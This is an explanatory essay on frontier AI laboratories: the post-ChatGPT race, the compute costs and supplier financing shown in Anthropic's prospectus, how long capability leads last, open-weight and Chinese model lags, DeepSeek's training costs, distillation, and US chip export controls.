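Other developers also became less open. Google published the size and training data of PaLM in 2022, but withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2 in its May 2023 report. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing interviews with current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Such an embargo would delay rivals, who had been able to use DeepMind's 2022 correction to OpenAI's scaling law as soon as it came out.

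*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of what AI developers disclose, gives an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The fall is partly due to changes in the questions and the addition of new companies. Developers tend to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks but too little about their methods for others to reproduce the results, much as in the GPT-4 report. The large American laboratories mostly rank in the middle. The index suggests that they want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

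### A new race, or an old one in public?

LaMDA, Claude and GPT-4 all existed in some form before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT did not start the competition to build such models. The clearest early evidence that a rival made a laboratory move faster is from December 2022, when Google reorganised its teams because of a competitor's product. I think ChatGPT did start a race to release chatbots among laboratories that had previously competed less urgently and mostly out of public view. It is harder to tell from these months whether it also made them train larger models sooner, because they largely released models they already had.

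The evidence on whether Google lowered its standards is more ambiguous. Google may have accepted Bard's errors because it feared losing ground to OpenAI. It may also have learned from ChatGPT that the public would tolerate a chatbot that was often wrong, in which case it had revised its estimate of the risk without lowering its standards. Pichai's remarks are consistent with either explanation, and both could be true.

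The GPT-4 report names "racing dynamics" that lower safety standards as a particular concern, and as one reason OpenAI spent six months on safety work before release. OpenAI also asked forecasters with good records how the launch might speed up the field. They predicted that waiting another six months or announcing the model more quietly would reduce the effect. OpenAI released GPT-4 without the further delay, and eight days later an open letter called on laboratories to pause training more powerful models.

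The report adds that, in recent launches, quiet publicity had proved to have limited effect when people could easily try a new ability. It does not name ChatGPT, but the description fits ChatGPT's launch as a free research preview, which reached a million people in under a week.

By late 2025 the roles had reversed, and Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI as Google's Gemini gained ground. Fortune (2025) reports that he promised in his memo to release a new reasoning model the following week, which beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests.

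## What makes a frontier laboratory: compute, money and methods

Between Google's "code red" in December 2022 and OpenAI's in late 2025, the lead in language models changed hands but stayed within a small group of companies. A frontier laboratory is an organisation that can train frontier models repeatedly, not just once. The group might be small because few companies can get the chips, few can pay for them, its members know methods that others don't, or few people can do the work. These explanations overlap, since money buys chips and attracts researchers.

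For years, outsiders had to guess at the leading laboratories' budgets. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it had to file before selling shares to the public, made some of that guesswork unnecessary on 26 October 2026.

### The size and price of a training run

The figures for the newer models are estimates by Epoch AI, and some are rough.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Plausible range, where given |
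|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | |

Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. The compute used in the largest known training run grew about 25-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 4, a period of a little over two years, or roughly fourfold a year. No well-supported public figure exists for the closed models of 2026.

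A laboratory could stay near the frontier without the largest training run. On these estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used less than a tenth as much compute as Grok 4. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and many companies could afford one run at that price. The price of a single final run therefore does little to explain why there are so few frontier laboratories.

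Keeping up is harder, because a developer with a fixed budget gains from better chips but still falls behind. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending and less of it to better hardware. For frontier models since 2018, the main cause has probably been the growing number of chips in each cluster. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a training run of a size that was unique in early 2025 should soon be ordinary.

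### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic reported revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, and took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its spending on compute grew more slowly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts that growth at fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
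|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | about 1,060% |
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | 201% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | 55% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

In 2023 Anthropic spent more than ten dollars on compute for every dollar it earned, so investors had to fund nearly all of that compute. By 2026 its revenue was enough to cover the whole compute bill.

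Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then lost $567 million in the third. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of computing capacity bought on short-term contracts, which cost far more than capacity under multi-year agreements. Customers wanted more than its existing machines could supply. A newcomer without long contracts would presumably pay these higher prices for much more of its capacity.

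Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. This is a poor measure of the cost of building models, because about $94 billion of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company.

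Most of the compute was for research and development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divides the bill for the first half of 2026 as follows:

| Use of compute | Cost |
|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (estimate) | at most $640 million |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate) | at least $5.93 billion |

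Anthropic's figure, in the last row, comes closest to the cost of remaining a frontier laboratory. It is about 120 times Cottier's central estimate for the cost of all the computing behind GPT-3. The comparison is loose. Anthropic's figure includes several models and its staff's own use of Claude, but covers only six months.

A company that only served a finished model would avoid most of this expense. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. It can spend that margin on its next model, whereas a laboratory with few customers has to finance its own from investors or another business.

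Anthropic has used little of its investors' money so far, and most of its large bills are still to come. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

### Suppliers that are also shareholders

The laboratories get part of the money for those bills from the companies they pay. Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI set the pattern in 2019. By late 2025 Microsoft had backed OpenAI with $13.75 billion and owned 27 percent of it, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and built data centres for it. Google had invested about $3 billion in Anthropic and agreed to supply it with a million of Google's AI chips.

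These partnerships let a laboratory use machines it could not yet afford to build. In return, the supplier gets a large customer and a share of any success. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $9.5 billion to its pretax profit, although Amazon had sold none of it. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Suppliers including Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing.

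UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), a summary of reporting by Fortune, describes a $63 billion deal between Anthropic and the chip company Broadcom. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company, which buys Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom covers the difference.

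Under a separate agreement, Anthropic can pay some of its rent by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes to Broadcom. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest. If Anthropic misses revenue targets, the rate rises to 13 percent and the notes may convert into shares at a 15 percent discount. Broadcom supplies the chips, lends Anthropic money to rent them and guarantees part of the lenders' risk. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School warned that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system.

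The investments give suppliers less control than the amounts suggest. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold shares without votes, while its seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Amazon, Google and Microsoft get their power over Anthropic from providing its computing and reselling its models. They also develop models of their own, and Anthropic warned investors that their interests might not match its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026).

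The suppliers therefore decide which laboratories get early access to large amounts of computing capacity on credit, and they have more reason to extend credit to a company whose revenue is already growing.

### Why the totals for future compute differ

Reports in autumn 2026 put Anthropic's commitments at between $518 billion and $900.9 billion. The lower figure came from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. A month later, Tom's Hardware added up the deals in the public version and got $782 billion to $807 billion, but that total doesn't include the same items as the Reuters figure.

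| Supplier (billions of dollars) | September total | October total |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, equipment leases | 161.2 | 161.2 |
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 |
| Amazon | 110 | 110 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 |
| SpaceXAI | 84.5 | 120.5 |
| AMD | 20 | 20 |
| Nscale and Lambda | not included | 85.9 |
| Google-designed chips for 2028 to 2031 | not included | 125 to 150 |
| Total | about 518 | about 782 to 807 |

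Some deals grew and new ones appeared between the two totals. The largest addition is an estimate for capacity that suppliers have not yet delivered. Another cited total, $542 billion to $567 billion, includes that estimate. It matches the October column if SpaceXAI, AMD and the two smaller suppliers are excluded and Microsoft is counted at its earlier $31.4 billion.

The sums also mix firm obligations with upper limits, though about 80 percent of the September total was firm. Anthropic has to pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the machines. Its contracts with SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, could cost up to $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the first few months of 2027.

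Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that the first figure excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments without a fixed commitment. The official total, which runs to 2045, is higher than the October tally even though it omits one of the tally's largest items, so it must include well over $200 billion in deals that could not be itemised in the tally.

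For the next few years, the payment dates matter more than the total. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, about a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. About half of the November total falls due before the end of 2030. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year, or one and a half times that revenue, once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic can pay only if it keeps growing or finding investors.

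### How much do secret methods matter?

A laboratory could also stay ahead because it knows something its rivals don't. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and estimated training compute by the usual rule. They then fitted this formula:

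ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The score is corrected for guessing and lies between 0 and 1. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, so the predicted score cannot exceed 100 percent. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a model's score from 50 percent to about 69 percent.

The period term measures progress that all developers share, such as improvements in published methods. The developer term measures the "secret sauce" of the title, which is whether one company's models consistently do better than their compute and date would predict. The remainder covers other differences between models from the same company.

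To compare these effects with compute, the MIT team asked how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount:

equivalent compute = 10^(effect / 0.79)

Shared progress had an effect of 0.69, equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. The most efficient developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, got as much from their compute as small developers would have got from about 60 times as much. DeepSeek's advantage over small developers was only 2.3-fold. Within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

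Across all the models, compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores, and among major developers 45 percent. At the frontier it mattered much more. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 percent, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6 percent. Mertens and colleagues divided the improvement as follows:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
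|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Differences between individual models | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have produced a larger gain than the actual one, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models. In a related calculation, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute.

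The result depends on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. OpenAI has not published the figure, so the study used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, about eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4 and the rest of the formula stayed the same, compute would account for about 2.2 of the 2.5 points and would still be the main cause. The study reached similar conclusions after excluding the models whose compute figures came from the same source, but this removed large closed models, which are of most interest here.

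The evidence on secret methods is weakest for the leading laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all have positive developer effects in the study's main sample, but the margins of error are so wide that the true advantage could be large or zero.

Among small models, the differences are clearer but harder to interpret. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score 15 percent needed about 50 times as much compute as the smallest one to do so at the end of the period. Nvidia made the later model, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a larger model and retraining it. The compute figure leaves out the larger model's training, so the comparison overstates the gain in efficiency.

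Many of the 809 models are versions of the same base models that other people adjusted for particular purposes, so the sample has fewer than 809 independent training runs. These adjustments help explain the wide variation. The main sample also excludes reasoning models, which spend extra compute while answering. When the team added ten of them, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor. The findings are therefore a better guide to the years up to early 2025 than to the models of 2026.

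The formula also separates compute and methods too sharply, because laboratories use compute to find better methods. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas calls small experiments essential before a long and costly run. The study counts only the compute that produced each released model, so if a laboratory spends a billion dollars on trial runs and finds a better method, the gain counts as an improvement in methods.

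xAI shows that a large run does not guarantee a lead. It trained Grok 4 on more text than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' newer methods. A laboratory seems to need methods close to the best available, but that doesn't mean it needs a secret that nobody else has.

### The contest for researchers

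Researchers take methods with them when they change employers, as some of OpenAI's did when they founded Anthropic. In 2025 Meta recruited from rival laboratories for a new AI group, and Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was trying to keep those people, so he is not a neutral source. Even at that price, a hundred recruits would cost $10 billion, about as much as Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter.

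Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That works out to nearly $1.9 million of compute per employee in the third quarter. Its workforce had grown by about 170 percent in a year, and its revenue over the preceding 12 months by about 1,200 percent.

Anthropic also said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code that September. This may reduce the number of engineers it needs, but the figure does not show who decided which experiments to run. A few people with good judgement about experiments could still be very valuable, because a bad choice can waste a very large training run.

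Talent probably does more to help a laboratory reach the frontier than to keep rivals out. A rival can hire away the laboratory's researchers and learn much of what they know, but hiring them does not transfer the laboratory's data centres or long-term contracts.

### What universities can still do

Universities train many of these researchers but cannot give them comparable computers. Longterm Wiki, a secondary compilation, reports that companies own 80 percent of AI supercomputers and that only 12 organisations have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Both figures need caution, as a count of large training runs soon goes out of date. But the concentration of computing power in companies is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that clusters grew mainly because developers bought more chips. Universities with ordinary research budgets can't buy chips at the same pace.

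The secret-sauce study, conducted at MIT, analysed the leading models but had to rely on outsiders' guesses about how much compute some of them took. In 2022, academics helped build BLOOM, a model of GPT-3's size, with public money and a company's engineers. They would now need far more of both to help build a frontier model.

The older kind of research is still possible with small models. Mertens and colleagues found the largest efficiency gains below the frontier, where a team can run many experiments. A university group can discover a better method there, but a company with more compute can then apply it at a scale the group cannot test.

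### Why so few stay at the front

The best explanation for why so few laboratories are at the frontier is that few can keep paying for rapidly growing amounts of compute. Owning chips is not enough. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the top laboratories, though their share is growing. SpaceXAI rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic, which competes directly with Musk's Grok models, so a company can evidently have more chips than it can use profitably itself.

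Anthropic stands out because it turned its compute into models that customers wanted, then used the revenue to secure more compute. This required good methods and skilled staff, but rivals could copy the methods and hire the staff more easily than they could match the resulting income and contracts. Google depends less on outside investors because it can finance the same process from its other businesses and designs its own chips.

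This process is also why joining the group has become harder. Anthropic started in 2021 with $124 million in funding. In the third quarter of 2026, its compute cost about $108 million a day, so that initial funding would have covered a little over one day.

The advantage depends on compute continuing to grow. Epoch AI expects the top laboratories to use a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, after which their compute could not grow much faster than total chip and data-centre production. Mertens and colleagues argue that progress at the frontier would then have to come more from better methods, and might slow considerably. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the minimum payments if that happened.

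## How long a lead lasts: followers and open-weight models

Few laboratories can afford to train frontier models, but other laboratories usually match a given model within about a year. A developer has a lead when its best model scores higher than any rival's on some agreed measure of ability. One way to time a lead is to count the months until a rival matches a particular model. Seven months after GPT-3, DeepMind had a matching model, Gopher. A second way is to count how long a model stays in first place before any newer model passes it, even one from the same company. A third is to compare the best closed models with the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

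### The Epoch Capabilities Index

All three methods need a scale that works for models released years apart. No single benchmark provides one, because a test hard enough for the models of 2026 would have given those of 2023 a score near zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks. Epoch AI fits a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, so that the scores come as close as possible to this curve:

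expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here s describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, the first GPT-4 is at about 126.

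According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. These are the longest stays:

| Model | Developer | Reached first place | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 |
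| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 |

Laboratories keep the lead for longer than their individual models do. OpenAI's o1-mini lost first place to another OpenAI model, o1, so the company led for 194 days in a row. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI also led from April 2025, when it released o3, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November.

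Some of the 17 changes may not be real, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score. In February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day. The models scored 155.9 and 155.6, each with a margin of error about ten points wide. The scores also shift when Epoch AI adds benchmarks and recalculates the index. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 to 160, but in a later version of the index GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points.

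### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

Epoch AI measures the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag separately, though people often treat them as the same because most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared Chinese open-weight models with closed ones on cyber tasks, and NDTV reported the results. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, has a more recent figure. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave another in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the passage.

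| Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models on cyber tasks, 2026 | AISI, in NDTV | 4 to 7 months |
| Chinese and American models on dozens of tests, late 2026 | 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months |
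| Chinese and American models, November 2026 | Amodei | "rarely more than 6-12 months" |

Amodei's figure is an upper limit, so it is consistent with a typical lag of six or seven months. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different ways of judging when one model has caught up with another.

To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI refits the index to many random samples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. Requiring a higher score in the main fit instead would raise the average lag from four months to six.

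The size of the gap also suggests a longer lag. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes a further difficulty. The frontier rises in steps, and a follower's score usually falls between two of them. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.4. GPT-5 Pro had scored 150.5 about six and a half months earlier, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.4 five months earlier. Counting from the weaker model overstates the lag, and counting from the stronger one understates it. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each group and measure the distance between the lines, although this can hide a sudden change of pace.

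The true gap may be wider than the gap in benchmark scores. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public tests. Closed laboratories also hold back some of their best models, so the comparison leaves those models out.

It is unclear whether followers are catching up. AISI's range for most of 2025 was six to ten months, so the lag on cyber tasks has shrunk. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models grew from three months (2023 to October 2025) to four. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks anxiety rather than test results leads many Americans to believe China is catching up. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* points out that Chinese models have stayed months behind throughout. The two views partly concern different things,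 since a country can keep pace with the frontier for years without getting closer to it.

### Why followers catch up and leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how both can happen at once. They write a model's performance as a function of the money spent on training compute:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

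The function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better methods. Operations per dollar on AI chips doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition about every nine months. Together, these improvements cut the cost of a given result about 3.6-fold a year. That fits an example Pilz and colleagues cite, in which the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

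For language models, Amodei put the decline at roughly fourfold a year in an early 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*.

Falling costs let more developers afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call an access effect. They also let the same budget buy a better model, which is a performance effect. An invented example shows how the two combine. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on each model, a follower spends $100 million, and efficiency quadruples every year. Suppose also that a model's score is 20 × log₁₀(budget in millions of dollars × efficiency).

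| Year | Efficiency | Leader's score | Follower's score | Cost of a score of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 40 | $1 billion |
| 1 | 4 | 72 | 52 | $250 million |
| 2 | 16 | 84 | 64 | $62.5 million |

The follower reaches the leader's original score of 60 after about 20 months, but by then the leader is at 80. In this example the lag depends on two numbers:

lag in years = ln(ratio of budgets) / ln(yearly growth in budget × efficiency)

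If both developers also tripled their budgets every year, the lag would fall to 11 months, although the leader would still be 20 points ahead. A short lag can therefore mean that the whole field is moving quickly. If only the leader tripled its budget, the lag would grow each year. Pilz and colleagues think this is closer to what has happened. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others, and they may also have methods they keep secret.

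Epoch AI's data include an example of the access effect. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, scored higher on the ECI than the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (133 versus 126) and took about a sixth of the training compute.

Followers can close the gap completely where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so more compute brought little benefit after that. A leader that loses its performance advantage can still keep its customers, because being first may have given it economies of scale. Revenue, at least, is far more concentrated than capability. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, although their models are only about half a year behind.

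The lag also matters for safety. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and to spread later as costs fall. Governments and companies have the time in between to prepare defences. If the leader releases its model's parameters, that time disappears, because others can use the model without paying to train it and nobody can recall the copies.

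### From LLaMA to Kimi

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered it to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted the parameters on the forum 4chan. The 13-billion-parameter version was small enough for many people to run, and it beat GPT-3 on most of Meta's benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters. Meta had trained it on a trillion tokens, or about 77 per parameter, compared with the Chinchilla ratio of 20.

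In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, which anyone could download and all but very large companies could use commercially. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 113 on the ECI. Other developers soon nearly matched that score with smaller models. Mistral 7B, from a French startup, scored 111 that September, and the 14-billion-parameter model in the first Qwen series, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 112.

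Llama 3 followed in April 2024, and in July Meta added a version with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the estimate for GPT-4. Meta said the model could compete with GPT-4, which was then 16 months old. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that releasing models openly did little harm to its business because Meta did not make its money by selling access to them.

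Chinese developers then took the lead in open-weight models. The table compares some of their models with the best model of any kind available on the day each came out.

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | Best model at the time | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 113 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 133 | o1 | 143 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 146 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 |
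| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | 152 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158 |

The gaps shrink from 13 points to 6, but measuring them on release days makes the follower look closer than it usually is, because it falls behind again as soon as a closed laboratory releases a better model.

Meta's next models did less well. Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, scored 130.5, while a DeepSeek model released two weeks earlier had scored 137.1 with less training compute. A year later Meta released Muse Spark, which scored higher than any open-weight model in Epoch AI's data, but offered it only through an API. Zuckerberg had written in July 2025 that safety concerns would make Meta careful about what it released openly. Meta may also have had commercial reasons, since a closed model can be sold and keeps Meta's methods from rivals.

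Alibaba has also kept some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3.7-Max, while Moonshot and Zhipu AI have continued to release theirs openly. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that AI researchers were still using Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 weeks after its release in June 2026, partly because it was fast. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to American frontier models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

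### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

The best-known claim about a cheap follower is about DeepSeek-V3. According to DeepSeek's technical report from December 2024, training took 2.788 million GPU hours: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer passages, and 5,000 for later training. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, that would cost $5.58 million.

The figure is plausible for what it covers. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that by the pre-training GPU-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. DeepSeek's Nvidia H800 chips can reach nearly 1,000 trillion at 16-bit precision and twice that at the 8-bit precision DeepSeek used for much of the work.

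The total leaves out most of the cost of developing such a model. DeepSeek says in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure also omits salaries and prices the 2,048 chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour. If the final run used about a quarter of all the computing, as Cottier estimated for GPT-3, the computing alone would have cost about $22 million.

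The report drew little attention from investors until DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, the largest such loss in American stock market history. BGR's *DeepSeek isn't as great as it seems* attributes the fall to the idea that better software could replace expensive hardware.

Amodei replied that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions, and that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older. He called the saving "on trend". His figures support this only roughly, because he did not give Sonnet's exact cost. If it was $30 million and costs fell fourfold a year, a similar model would cost about $11 million to train after 9 months and $7.5 million after 12. DeepSeek's $5.58 million is below both figures, but Amodei said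 Sonnet was still notably better on many tests.

Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, so he had reason to play down its achievement, but his account has held up reasonably well. Anthropic's compute bill nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, whereas the company should have needed less compute if efficiency simply replaced hardware. The increase is what one would expect from the performance effect, since each dollar of compute buys a better model as methods improve. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the real news was that a Chinese company had joined the few that could train such models.

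### Training on rivals' answers

Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce them. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford did this with the smallest LLaMA model and 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. The result, Alpaca, followed instructions far better than the original model.

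Distillation could shorten a follower's lag, because a developer can skip much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. It helps less with passing the leader, because that requires solving problems that no existing model can answer. In testimony to the US Senate, Anthropic's head of national security policy accused Chinese laboratories of using distillation to stay close behind and make up for their lack of chips (Chhabra, 2025). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from it. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because text from American models is widespread on the web and can enter training data without deliberate copying.

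Laboratories with closed models have tried to make distillation harder by blocking suspicious use and hiding their models' chains of reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a report that DeepSeek is now struggling because this reasoning is hidden. The US government has considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories over distillation, according to Axios.

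### Export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. To comply, Nvidia designed the H800 with slower connections between chips, but the government restricted it too in October 2023. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US now has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

For a sixteenfold difference in budgets, the formula from the invented example gives a lag of two years, or 13 months if both sides tripled their spending every year. The observed lag is about half the 13-month figure. The comparison is crude, because several American companies share the country's computers and use many of them to serve customers. Chinese developers can also read published research, rent chips in other countries and, if the accusations are right, distil American models. Any of these could partly explain why the observed lag is shorter.

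DeepSeek's success led some people to conclude that the controls had failed. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that it made them more important. The diffusion model partly supports this view, since better methods multiply the value of every chip and so help most where there are many chips. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to develop alternatives, and DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. Huawei's chips are still far behind Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's next accelerator at 2 petaflop/s at 4-bit precision and Nvidia's Rubin at 50. Qian adds that China's plentiful electricity can't make up for the shortage of advanced chips.

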